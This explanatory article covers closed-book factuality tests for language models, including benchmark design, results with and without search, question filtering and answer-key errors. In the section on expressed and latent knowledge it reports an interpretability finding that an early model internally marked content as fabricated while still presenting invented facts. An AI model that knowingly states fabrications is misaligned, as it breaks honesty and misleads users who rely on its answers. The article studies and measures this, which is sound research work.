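# Testing the factual accuracy of language models without search or other tools

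## What a closed-book factuality test is

A closed-book factuality test measures how accurately a language model answers factual questions from memory. The evaluator gives the model a question without web search, documents or other tools, so the answer has to come from the model's weights, the numbers that are adjusted in training and stay fixed while people use the model. Weights are also called parameters, and researchers call the facts a model can draw on from them alone its parametric knowledge.

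*Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of a widely used closed-book factuality test, includes a question asking which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the men's 2022 World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. With search off, a model may name Weghorst, which is correct, or his better-known teammate Virgil van Dijk, which is wrong. It may also reply that it doesn't know, or that the user should look the match up. A reply like this, which declines to give an answer, is called an abstention. A wrong answer that is hedged still counts as wrong, not as an abstention. Under OpenAI's grading rules, for example, a reply that names Weghorst and adds that van Dijk may also have scored is incorrect.

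The second time, the evaluator turns search on, which makes it a search-assisted test. The same outcomes are possible, but for different reasons. The model most likely finds a match report and takes the name from it. If the answer is still wrong, the cause may be the search query, the page the model found or how it read that page. A correct answer is now weak evidence about what the weights store, because a model whose weights contain nothing about Weghorst can still answer correctly.

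### How facts get into the weights

Nobody enters facts into a language model one at a time. Developers train it on a very large body of text, and the basic task is to predict missing words. In most current models the missing word is the next one. The model assigns a text of N words the probability

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_N)=\prod_{t=1}^{N}p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}),$$

that is, the probability of each word given the words before it, all multiplied together. Training nudges the weights so that real text gets a higher probability. Much of this is a matter of grammar and style, but some words are hard to predict without a fact. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, used the sentence "Dante was born in" followed by a blank. Grammar narrows the blank to a place or a date. Only the fact narrows it to Florence.

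The words a model is trained to predict affect what it retains. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) worked with T5, a Google model trained to restore blanked-out stretches of text. When they gave the largest version extra training with the blanks placed on names and dates in Wikipedia sentences, its score on a set of quiz questions rose from 42.3% to 51.0%.

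*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence that the facts come from the training text. The researchers trained small models in pairs, one on ordinary text and the other on an anonymized version of it. With no documents to consult, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the ordinary text got 40.3% of a set of fill-in-the-blank facts right, while its counterpart got 3.8%.

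A model can fail to learn a fact that appears in its training data because, as Roberts and colleagues pointed out, the training objective does not guarantee that it will learn any particular fact. *NanoKnow* (2026) supports this with results from nanochat, a family of small models whose training data researchers can search. The models did better on questions whose answers the training data supported, and larger models did better than smaller ones. But every model improved a great deal when the researchers placed a passage that contained the answer, taken from the same training data, next to the question, which means they had not been able to reproduce enough of that text unaided.

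Rare facts are the hardest for a model to retain, because each sentence in the training data changes the weights only slightly. Thousands of pages mention that Paris is the capital of France, and their effects add up, but a minor footballer's birthplace may appear on only two pages, and later training on other text can erase their effect. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) lists rare facts, recent facts and contradictory training data among the sources of unsupported answers.

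A model cannot recall facts from after its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data effectively ends. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on July 24, gives the model's cutoff as May 2026, so the result of a June election is not in its weights. Models also tend to be weak on events from the last months before a cutoff, because most of what people will eventually write about those events has not been written by then.

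### Factuality, faithfulness and "hallucination"

A closed-book test measures factuality, which is agreement with the world as sources outside the model establish it. The test supplies no document, so it cannot detect failures of faithfulness, which is agreement with a document that someone has supplied. Bang and colleagues imagine a document which states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, and a user who asks where the Games took place according to that document. A model that answers "Paris" is right about the world but unfaithful to the document. Such unfaithfulness would be a serious fault in a tool that summarises contracts.

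The word "hallucination" covers both, and even specialists use it differently. Bang and colleagues want to reserve it for output that is inconsistent with the user's input or the training data. Under their definition, a model with a cutoff of September 2023 that calls Tokyo the most recent Summer Games is wrong (Paris came later) but is not hallucinating, because its answer matches its training data. The same model would be hallucinating if it described the fine collection of a Hong Kong bookshop that never existed. Bang and colleagues complain that two frequently cited surveys blur this distinction by counting factual errors in general as hallucinations.

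Developers mostly follow the looser usage. OpenAI defines hallucinations as false outputs or answers that evidence does not support. In the Claude Opus 5 card, Anthropic uses "factual hallucinations" for errors on a closed-book test and "input hallucination" for misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or earlier user messages. To interpret a claim that a model "hallucinates less", a reader needs to know which of these the developer measured.

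The distinction also matters for fixing errors. A model that abstains when uncertain makes fewer unsupported statements, but abstaining adds no information. Giving the model documents to consult does add information, but the model may misread them. On a closed-book test, the Tokyo answer is wrong whichever set of terms is used, so "wrong answer" is the safer term.

### From LAMA to SimpleQA

In 2019, Petroni and colleagues built LAMA, one of the earliest widely used probes of this sort. They started with facts written as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). For each of the main factual relations, they wrote a sentence template by hand, left the object blank, and had each model rank about 21,000 candidate words for the gap. LAMA included up to 1,000 facts for each of 41 relations in Wikidata, a public database, along with common-sense statements and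 305 reading-comprehension questions that they rewrote as sentences with a gap. They counted a model as knowing a fact if it correctly predicted the missing word.

This definition suited the models of the time, chiefly BERT, which filled in missing words and did not hold conversations. But every answer had to be a single word from the list, and no model could abstain, because a ranking always has a top entry.

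Roberts and colleagues moved to ordinary questions and called the task "closed-book question answering". Earlier systems had either received a passage containing the answer or searched a collection for one, as in an open-book exam. Roberts and colleagues took three existing question sets, ignored the documents that came with them, and trained T5 to answer from the question alone. Accuracy rose with model size on all three sets. The largest models, at about 11 billion parameters, beat most of the systems that could look things up, which was surprising in 2020. They also noted that the model made up realistic-looking answers when it was unsure, a problem that later tests took much more seriously.

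TruthfulQA, from 2021, tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, which they can learn from human writing. Bang and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the test was largely saturated because its questions had entered models' training data. They also found incorrect reference answers and overly harsh scoring.

The older quiz sets had also become too easy for the leading models by the time OpenAI released SimpleQA on October 30, 2024. It has 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time, and OpenAI picked most of them because one of its earlier models had got them wrong. Graders sort replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted. The last category most clearly separates SimpleQA from LAMA and the 2020 work, because a model that says it doesn't know is no longer graded the same as one that invents a name. Google DeepMind's *Evals* page now lists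 SimpleQA Verified, a 1,000-question benchmark that its makers describe as a test of short-form factuality and parametric knowledge.

### What developers report at release

Developers now commonly include closed-book results in the documents they publish about their models. OpenAI reported results for SimpleQA and for PersonQA, a set of questions about people, in a May 2025 version of its *Safety evaluations hub*. It described these results as "base performance without the ability to browse the web" and expected browsing to improve some of them.

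Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on the public part of AA-Omniscience, a benchmark covering 41 topics, and stated that the model had to answer from its own knowledge, without web search or a knowledge base. In a September 2026 card for a later model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that, on closed-book factual questions, the model abstained less often than its predecessor and gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones.

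The practice is not universal. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead uses ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors. This is a reasonable test, and arguably closer to what users care about, but it measures something different. OpenAI selected hallucination-prone cases and warns that the error rates are much higher than those in ordinary use. Comparing these rates with a closed-book score from another company's card would not show which model has more factual knowledge.

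### Expressed and latent knowledge

A closed-book test records a model's replies, which show its expressed knowledge. The evaluator has to infer its latent knowledge, meaning the facts held in the weights whether or not the model produces them when asked.

Petroni and colleagues found that, for some relations, a differently worded template got better answers from the same model, so they argued that LAMA measured only a lower bound on what models know. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) reports a larger effect from putting a few worked examples before the question, which drastically improved standard models' predictions. The examples showed which relation the question was about but did not contain the missing fact, so the models must often have had more relevant information than their first answers suggested.

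But the lower-bound argument only deals with wrong answers, and correct answers can make a model seem to know more than it does. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review of this research, describes evidence that BERT could guess some LAMA answers from superficial cues in the wording. For example, an Italian-sounding name suggests an Italian birthplace. BERT's accuracy also dropped steeply when researchers added an irrelevant statement or a negation to the prompt, which one would not expect if it knew the facts firmly. A raw score can therefore overstate or understate what the weights hold, depending on whether lucky guesses outnumber failures to produce a known fact.

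A single reply also depends partly on chance, because a model may give different answers to the same question on different tries. When OpenAI asked its models SimpleQA questions 100 times each, the more frequent answers were more likely to be correct.

A wrong answer can therefore mean either that the fact is missing from the model's weights or that the model failed to retrieve it, which researchers describe as a distinction between encoding and recall. The model's internals may also contain some sign that the answer is invented. Anthropic looked for such mismatches between internals and output in an early version of Claude Opus 5, using a tool that turns the model's internal activity into short verbal descriptions. It repeatedly found that the model internally represented content as a fabrication while producing invented facts. Anthropic ran this analysis on transcripts that its monitoring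 had already flagged as concerning, so the results don't show how often this happens, and they depend on the tool's descriptions being accurate. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a confident wrong answer reflects all the information available to the model.

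## Why taking the tools away makes factual errors easier to see

Before writing questions, an evaluator has to decide what the test should measure. A law firm choosing a research assistant wants to know how often the finished product, including search, gives a wrong answer. A developer checking whether a new training method makes a model invent fewer facts wants to see the model's own errors, many of which search hides. For example, most current models would probably answer the Weghorst question correctly with search on, so the evaluator would learn little about any of them.

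Closed-book tests help developers because they usually spread models' scores further apart and leave fewer possible causes for each error. They also force a model that lacks the answer to guess or abstain. All of these effects have exceptions, and some people doubt that these errors are worth exposing.

### Search narrows the gap between models

He, Li and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest comparison of models with and without search in *Chinese SimpleQA*, a set of 3,000 short Chinese questions modelled on OpenAI's SimpleQA. They ran 41 models closed-book, then gave seven of them a retrieval system that passed Google results to the model with the question. The scores below are F-scores, which combine the share of all questions a model got right with the share it got right among those it attempted.

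| Model | Closed-book | With retrieval | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.7 | 81.8 | 22.1 |
| Qwen-Max | 57.4 | 81.2 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 50.2 | 79.4 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 41.1 | 79.3 | 38.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.8 | 79.3 | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.9 | 75.7 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.3 | 72.5 | 55.2 |

Retrieval narrowed the gap between GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, and Qwen2.5-3B, a very small one from Alibaba, from 42.4 points to 9.3. The lower a model's closed-book score, the more it gained from retrieval. Even Qwen2.5-3B with retrieval beat GPT-4o without it.

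Some simple arithmetic shows why this happens. Suppose the search results settle the answer on a share *c* of the questions, and that every model gets a share *a* of those right. On the remaining questions a model falls back on memory, with its closed-book accuracy *k*. Its accuracy with search is then

$$A_{\text{search}} = c\,a + (1-c)\,k .$$

The term *ca* is the same for every model, so it cancels when one model's score is subtracted from another's, and a closed-book gap of $k_1-k_2$ shrinks to $(1-c)(k_1-k_2)$ with retrieval. The gap fell from 42.4 to 9.3, which gives a *c* of about 0.78, and the scores of GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-3B then give an *a* of about 0.88. With those values, the formula predicts the other five models' retrieval scores to within 2.5 points. This check is rough because F-scores are not plain accuracies, but it suggests that a shared supply of answers accounts for most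 of the narrowing.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the question set favoured search because He and colleagues deleted questions whose search results contradicted each other and had human checkers find each answer with a search engine. With messier questions, *c* and *a* would both be lower, and more of the gap would remain.

Newer models show a similar pattern on a specialist subject. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) tested models with and without tools on 250 questions about inertial confinement fusion, a method of producing fusion energy by compressing a small fuel capsule. The same panel of judges marked both sets of answers. Gemma 4, one of Google's smaller models, scored 34.7 without tools and 48.5 or 49.4 with them, depending on which of two research systems supplied the literature. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 gained much less. Retrieval narrowed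 the gap, but Gemma 4 still finished below the study's top four models.

Search can almost eliminate the differences between models when the questions are easier to look up. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models without tools and got F-scores from 11.1 to 55.6. They state that enabling tools gives "near perfect performance", though they publish no figure, and conclude that the benchmark is suitable only for measuring parametric knowledge. As with the Chinese set, this ceiling is partly due to question selection, because they had used search-assisted models to find and remove questions on which sources disagreed.

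### Scores and rankings in the FACTS suite

Google DeepMind's FACTS suite includes both kinds of test. Its Parametric part has 2,104 closed-book questions, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. Its Search part has 1,884 questions, many of which require several facts in sequence, and every model uses the same search tool. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, published accuracy for 15 models on both. Eight of them show the range, with each model's rank among the 15 in brackets:

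| Model | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% (1) | 83.8% (1) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% (2) | 63.9% (13) |
| Grok 4 | 58.6% (3) | 75.3% (3) |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% (5) | 77.7% (2) |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.2% (7) | 62.4% (14) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7% (9) | 60.0% (15) |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% (14) | 67.9% (7) |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.8% (15) | 67.3% (8) |

The gap between the best and worst models is 60.6 points on Parametric and 23.8 on Search. The statistical uncertainty is about two points either way on both, so the wider spread on Parametric lets an evaluator tell more models apart. Nine of the 15 models score between 60.0% and 67.9% on Search, while the same nine range from 15.8% to 63.2% on Parametric.

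The models' rankings on the Parametric and Search parts also differ a great deal. The rank correlation is only about 0.23, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3 keep their places, but Gemini 2.5 Pro drops from second to thirteenth and GPT-5 mini rises from fourteenth to seventh. In the Chinese comparison, by contrast, retrieval narrowed the gaps between scores but left the models in almost the same order. The Search part must therefore also measure something that the Parametric part doesn't, most obviously skill at searching.

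FACTS is weaker evidence than the Chinese comparison because its two parts use different questions, which the researchers filtered in different ways. They dropped some of the Search questions because Gemini models could answer them, which may have lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking by several places. Measuring how much the search tool changes the rankings requires giving models the same questions with and without it.

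Search can also widen the gap between models. Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 13.2 points on Parametric and by 19.9 on Search, which Google DeepMind's announcement, *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), describes as 35% and 55% fewer errors, respectively. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested models with similar closed-book scores and found that search raised the accuracy of qwen3-8b by 27.0 points and that of the much larger gpt-oss-120b by 42.1. The study asked about facts that go out of date, such as whether someone is still alive or how much a company earned last quarter. Memorised facts are presumably of limited use for these questions, so most of the difference comes from how well each model uses search. In that case, *a* in the formula above differs between models.

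A closed-book test should distinguish between models better when some of them have learned the facts in question and others have not. If none of them could have learned the facts, taking search away will not reveal any difference between them.

### Search adds possible causes of error

One question in FACTS Search is how many solo studio albums the person with the most-followed Instagram account in 2017 had released before then. The answer is two. Suppose a model replies "three". It may have searched for the wrong year, or the search engine may not have returned a good discography. The model may also have found the right page but counted a live album, or identified the person from memory without checking. An evaluator who sees only the reply can't tell which of these errors to fix.

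Some of these causes lie outside the model. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a test of models that browse the web, used a single search service and warns that a model's apparent skill may partly reflect what that service has indexed. Cheng and colleagues gave every model the Brave search engine because they expected results to depend heavily on the tool. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but the scores still measure each model combined with Brave, and a product that uses another engine might do better or worse.

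Other errors arise after the search has succeeded. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, open-weight models sometimes answered from the snippets on the results page and sometimes opened a page. On sports questions, 20.2% of the answers based on snippets alone were out of date (53 of 262), compared with 2.1% of those citing a page the model had opened, although that is just one answer out of 48. A developer who mistook those 53 errors for gaps in the model's knowledge would try to fix the wrong problem.

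Researchers need more runs to separate these causes. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) put 1,000 questions to five small models under four conditions: no documents (closed-book), passages found by matching keywords, passages found by matching meaning, and relevant evidence supplied directly (the "oracle" condition). A model that fails even with the oracle passage has a reading problem. If it succeeds with the oracle passage but fails with ordinary search results, retrieval is probably the problem. The researchers also sorted the questions by whether each model could already answer them, to see when documents helped and when they did harm. That comparison required the closed-book run as a baseline.

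A closed-book error can have more than one cause. The model may not have encoded the fact, or it may have failed to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tests for these separately. Sometimes the reference answer is wrong. But there are fewer possible causes than when the model uses tools, and a developer whose new model makes more closed-book errors than the old one doesn't have to check whether the search engine changed.

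### Without search, a model has to guess or abstain

When a model with search doesn't know a fact, it can look it up, so testers see how it behaves without the answer only when the search fails. In a closed-book test, they can see this on every question the model can't answer.

Testing without tools can reveal large differences in error rates between models that perform similarly with search. On FACTS Search, GPT-5 mini answered 67.9% of the questions correctly and abstained on 22.5%, while Grok 4 Fast, a small model from xAI, answered 67.3% correctly and abstained on 20.9%. That leaves roughly 10% and 12% wrong. On the Parametric part, which tests models without search, both again had nearly the same accuracy, about 16%. But GPT-5 mini abstained on 67.6% of those questions and Grok 4 Fast on only 14.4%, so GPT-5 mini was wrong on about 16% of all the questions and Grok 4 Fast on about 70%.

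Across all 15 models, abstention rates ranged from 1.4% to 67.6% on Parametric and from 3.7% to 26.9% on Search. An abstention counts as a failure to answer correctly, so differences in willingness to answer, as well as in knowledge, contribute to the 60-point spread in Parametric accuracy scores.

In SimpleQA Verified, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 were right almost equally often when they attempted a question, 53.8% and 54.1% of the time. But GPT-5 attempted 94.6% of the questions, and Claude Opus 4 only 35.5%. GPT-5 therefore gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones. Its error share (wrong answers divided by all questions asked) was about 44%, against 16% for Claude Opus 4. Which model is preferable depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be.

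Even without tools, the evaluator's instructions can hide what a model does when it lacks an answer. In its closed-book runs, LiveBrowseComp tells models to "commit to your best answer". This is sensible for measuring how much a model can produce from memory, but it discourages abstention. An evaluator who wants to see how a model handles gaps in its knowledge has to accept "I don't know" as a reply.

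### The case for testing only with search

The AI researcher Florian Brand argued in July 2026 that if AI products use search, only test results with search matter. His argument has a lot of merit, because a closed-book test penalises a model for not memorising facts it could look up in seconds, and some memorised facts become outdated. Brand and colleagues also found that larger models within each family generally scored higher on closed-book tests, so a buyer who relied on those scores might pay for a large model when a small one with search would have done nearly as well.

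One can go further and argue that models should hold as few facts as possible. *Knowledgeless Language Models* tests this idea with small models trained on anonymised text, in which numbered placeholders replace names. The models could still learn grammar and how to follow a text, but they had few names to attach facts to. When someone asks such a model a question, software swaps the names for placeholders and restores them in the answer.

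The researchers then gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model of this kind and an ordinary model of the same size a Wikipedia search tool that each could choose to use. On Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries, the knowledgeless model got 44.9% right and the ordinary one 38.2%. The knowledgeless model also gave fewer unsupported answers (13.2% against 21.5%). On the closed-book LAMA facts, however, knowledgeless models trained at the same scale had scored 2.1% and ordinary ones 27.3%, so choosing by the closed-book result would have meant choosing the model that did worse with search.

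*Search From the Start* (2026) provides similar evidence from small models trained from the beginning to issue search queries. On FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change over time, its 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 8.4% without search and 26.4% with it. An ordinary model of that size scored 10.2% without search. The two scores without search are too close to distinguish the models, and they don't measure how much the search-trained model gains from searching.

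These are all small research models, and the knowledgeless ones also had extra training for each benchmark. The experiments don't show that the approach works for a leading model that writes software or long reports, but they are enough to show that a better closed-book score doesn't always mean a better product.

Maksym Andriushchenko, also an AI researcher, replied to Brand that agents cannot search for every statement. On FACTS Search, models made between 3.2 and 4.7 searches per question on average. At that rate, checking a report with 200 factual statements would take between 630 and 950 searches. Most statements are easier to check than FACTS questions, so the true number would be lower, but an agent would still have to rely on memory for many statements. Models also don't always use a search tool when they have one. In the knowledgeless experiment, the ordinary model called the tool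 on only 41% of the Natural Questions items.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis' announcement of its own closed-book benchmark, gives another reply: a model needs knowledge to know what to search for. Its example is a question about "MCP", which in AI software usually means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that has never learned this may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find pages about something else. The knowledgeless results don't settle this point, because most questions in sets like Natural Questions already name the thing to look up. The anonymisation also missed 10–13% of the names and left numbers and dates in place, so those models still had some facts.

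But this reply supports some closed-book questions much more than others. A model has to recognise "MCP" to search well, but it can find the longitude of Lilongwe, a question in SimpleQA Verified, by typing the question into a search engine. Tests of rare facts mostly measure knowledge that a model could look up this way. They may still be a useful proxy for the background knowledge that guides a search, but someone would have to show that the two kinds of knowledge are correlated.

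Andriushchenko's point is a better defence of such tests. An agent may well make claims about rare facts without searching, and a habit of guessing would then do harm. The amount of harm depends on how often a product leaves such claims unchecked, which none of these benchmarks measures.

Closed-book tests could therefore distinguish between models better without mattering more. The Chinese SimpleQA comparison is good evidence that they distinguish better on stable facts that search can find, and the FACTS results are consistent with this. To show that closed-book tests matter more, researchers would have to record the errors that people encounter in deployed use and find that closed-book scores predict those errors better than search-assisted scores do.

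## Choosing the questions

An evaluator can write new questions or use an existing set. Either way, the rules for selecting the questions determine what a score means. SimpleQA, SimpleQA Verified, FACTS Parametric and AA-Omniscience all consist of short factual questions, but 40% correct on one is not comparable with 40% on another.

### One answer that stays true

OpenAI hired people it calls AI trainers to browse the web and write the SimpleQA questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules they followed. A trainer could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" are both right, so the question had to ask for the city or the company. A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers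 matched and the sources came from at least two websites.

Requiring a single answer makes grading easy, since the grader only has to compare a name or a date with the reference answer. It also rules out questions such as why a war began or how well a drug works. In SimpleQA, 32.8% of the answers are dates, 24.1% are people and 15.3% are numbers, so a SimpleQA score is weak evidence about a model's reliability on the excluded kinds of question.

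For AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis used a software agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 to write questions from source documents, then revise or drop the ambiguous ones. One draft question was which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases do, so the agent revised the question to specify the Privy Council case decided in 2020. It dropped a question about how much copper the Bingham Canyon mine would produce at a certain price.

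The answer should also stay the same over time. Trainers for SimpleQA could ask who Meredith's partner is in Season 13 of *Grey's Anatomy*, but not without naming the season. All the questions had to be answerable by the end of 2023. Sets without such a rule go out of date. Bang and colleagues point to a TruthfulQA question whose reference answer says that recreational cannabis is illegal everywhere in Asia. Thailand decriminalised cannabis for a while after the set came out, so a correct answer during that time would have been marked wrong.

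However, a set of stable facts can't show how often a model gives outdated answers, such as naming a company's former chief executive as the current one. Artificial Analysis compromised by favouring recent sources, and considers it reasonable that models with early cutoffs lose some points. The effect was small at launch, because fewer than 2% of the questions first became answerable in 2025.

### Sources and rarity

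Cheng and colleagues required every answer in FACTS Parametric to be supported by Wikipedia, because developers almost certainly train their models on it. When a model answers wrongly, it is therefore more likely to have failed to learn or recall the fact than never to have encountered it. SimpleQA has no such rule, but Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of its 4,326 questions. The next most common source is Fandom, a site that hosts fan-written wikis, with 410 questions.

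For most commercial models, outsiders can't check whether the page was in the training data. The rule also produces more questions on subjects that Wikipedia covers well, such as sport and entertainment, than on subjects like building regulations. AA-Omniscience draws on official documentation and other authoritative publications, which are closer to what professionals look up. However, it is less certain that a given model was trained on those pages.

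Questions about well-known facts no longer separate the leading models, so these question sets cover less widely known facts. Cheng and colleagues started from questions that reflect the interests of many users, such as "kevin abstract hometown". Popular topics turned out to be too easy, so they picked the least frequent qualifying topics and then filtered for difficulty. The final set therefore reflects user interests less closely than the starting pool does. Artificial Analysis wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer.

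For HalluLens, Bang and colleagues sorted Wikipedia pages into ten groups by harmonic centrality, which is higher for pages that can be reached from other pages in few links. They took 500 pages from each group and had a language model write a question from a random section of each page. Because the set includes both well-known and obscure pages, they could report results by difficulty. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet gave wrong answers more often on the obscure pages, while Llama 3.1 405B's error rate stayed fairly constant across the groups. An overall average would have hidden this difference. Centrality is only a rough guide to how obscure a fact is, though, since a central page can contain obscure facts.

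### Subjects and language

SimpleQA has 858 questions on science and technology, 709 on politics and 550 on art, but it also contains clusters of similar questions. Haas and colleagues found that 119 questions ask when Colombian municipalities were founded. Smaller clusters cover Indian vehicle-registration offices and episodes of *South Park*. Haas and colleagues suspect that the trainers' incentives led them to write many similar questions. These clusters distort the score, because a model that happened to learn one list of founding dates for Colombian municipalities could gain 2.7 points.

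To produce SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues cut the set down in steps and measured the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro after each step:

| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove questions with similar meaning | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4 |
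| Remove sources whose publishers restrict AI use | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance answer types and topics | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Correct or remove non-numeric answers on which sources conflict | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| Remove numeric answers on which sources conflict | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range for numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove questions that three chosen models all answer correctly | 1,000 | 55.6 |

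The balancing step reduced the share of answers that are dates, which is 22% in the final set. The publisher step was meant to respect websites' limits on how AI companies use their pages. It probably also improved the test by removing questions whose sources some developers may have left out of training.

The 6,000 AA-Omniscience questions cover 42 topics in six fields: business; law; health; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. Artificial Analysis chose these fields partly because they account for 44% of US wages. At launch, different models led in different fields, so giving more weight to health than to law could have changed which model came first overall. For a buyer with one use in mind, the results for the relevant field are more useful than the overall ranking.

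All AA-Omniscience questions are in English, and many of the sources come from the US and the UK, which Artificial Analysis lists as a limitation. Translating the questions would only partly fix this, because a question about *South Park* is still about American television when it is translated into Polish. He et al. built a separate set of questions for Chinese and plan to extend it to more languages. Testing a product for Polish users requires questions in Polish about things that people in Poland ask about.

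### Adversarial filtering

Makers of question sets also find hard questions by adversarial filtering, which means putting candidate questions to one or more models and keeping the ones the models get wrong. This quickly produces a set on which models have room to improve, but it changes what the score means. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose an evaluator writes 10,000 questions, model A gets 1,000 of them wrong, and the evaluator keeps only those 1,000. If A gives the same answers again, it scores 0% on the kept set. It would also score 0% if it had missed only 200 of the 10,000 and the evaluator had kept those. The score therefore doesn't measure A's error rate on the full set, which is 10% in the first case and 2% in the second.

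Real models don't always give the same answer to the same question. If 500 of A's 1,000 errors were on questions it never gets right and 500 were on questions it gets right half the time, A would answer about 250 of the kept questions correctly on a second run. Its score would be 25%, even though the model hadn't changed.

Now the evaluator tests three more invented models, again assuming that answers don't vary between runs:

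| Invented model | Errors on all 10,000 | Accuracy on all 10,000 | Errors on the 1,000 kept | Accuracy on the 1,000 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, used for filtering | 1,000 | 90% | 1,000 | 0% |
| B, a later model from another company | 1,000 | 90% | 500 | 50% |
| C, A's successor | 1,000 | 90% | 800 | 20% |
| D, a later and less accurate model | 1,500 | 85% | 600 | 40% |

B is exactly as accurate as A on the full set but beats it by 50 points on the kept set. B's other 500 errors were on questions that A got right, and the evaluator threw those questions away. Even D, which is less accurate than A, finishes 40 points ahead of it. A model's error rate on the kept set is the share of A's mistakes that it repeats:

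$$P(\text{model wrong}\mid A\text{ wrong})=\frac{P(\text{both wrong})}{P(A\text{ wrong})}.$$

For A itself, this is 1. Any later model will get some of A's questions right, so it will seem to have improved on A even if it hasn't. C gains less than B because it shares more of A's mistakes, as a successor trained on similar data might.

The filter for SimpleQA was looser than this. Trainers saw answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question if at least one answer was wrong, so GPT-4o still got 38.2% of the final set right. Wei and colleagues also tested Anthropic's models to check whether the set was hard only for OpenAI's, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right. The questions were therefore hard for other models too, but this doesn't show that the filter was fair, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 35% of the questions, compared with 1% for GPT-4o,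 and a larger share of the answers it did give were right.

Haas and colleagues used three models from different companies: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When choosing among similar questions, they preferred those that all three models had missed, and at the end they removed questions that all three had answered correctly. This spreads the disadvantage over three companies' models, but models from other companies don't share it. The final step also lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score by 2.8 points. They deliberately made the set harder at this step because cleaning had made it easier, so the level of the scores is partly their choice.

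For FACTS Parametric, Cheng and colleagues tested candidate questions on five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and kept only the questions that all five got wrong. They chose open-weight models because they planned to evaluate commercial ones, which is a sensible way to avoid penalising any of the models being compared, though the set would be unfair to those five. The set may also be biased by its use of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which found the answers treated as correct at this stage with a search tool. Human annotators later checked these answers, but questions that Gemini could not answer even with search were less likely to reach them.

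Some older evidence suggests that filtering affects rankings in practice. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) tested 18 models on four English-language datasets and found that model ranks varied widely and randomly as the filtering model got stronger. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) warns that filtering can also remove whole skills that the filtering model has mastered, which leaves a less varied set. Both papers are about language understanding rather than recall of facts, but the selection problem is the same.

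A simple remedy is to set aside a random sample of questions before filtering and report results on both the sample and the filtered set. In the example above, 500 random questions from the original 10,000 would be enough to estimate A's error rate of 10% to within about 2.6 points. The estimate would still apply only to questions this evaluator wrote, which may differ from what users ask.

### Wrong reference answers

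Filtering also increases the proportion of wrong answers in the answer key. If 100 of the 10,000 reference answers are wrong, a model that answers those questions correctly is marked wrong. Almost all 100 questions will then be among the 1,000 the evaluator keeps, which raises the answer key's error rate from 1% to nearly 10%.

OpenAI estimated the error rate for SimpleQA by having a third trainer answer 1,000 of the questions. The automatic grader marked 56 of these answers as wrong. Wei and colleagues reviewed the 56 and found that the grader was wrong in 15 cases and the third trainer in 13. The other 28 were real faults in the questions, which gives an error rate of about 3%. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that did not specify driving or flying distance. On others, reputable sources disagreed, for example about when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve. Some had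 two correct answers, such as one asking in which year John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was on show at the Pacific National Exhibition (it was there in both 2014 and 2015).

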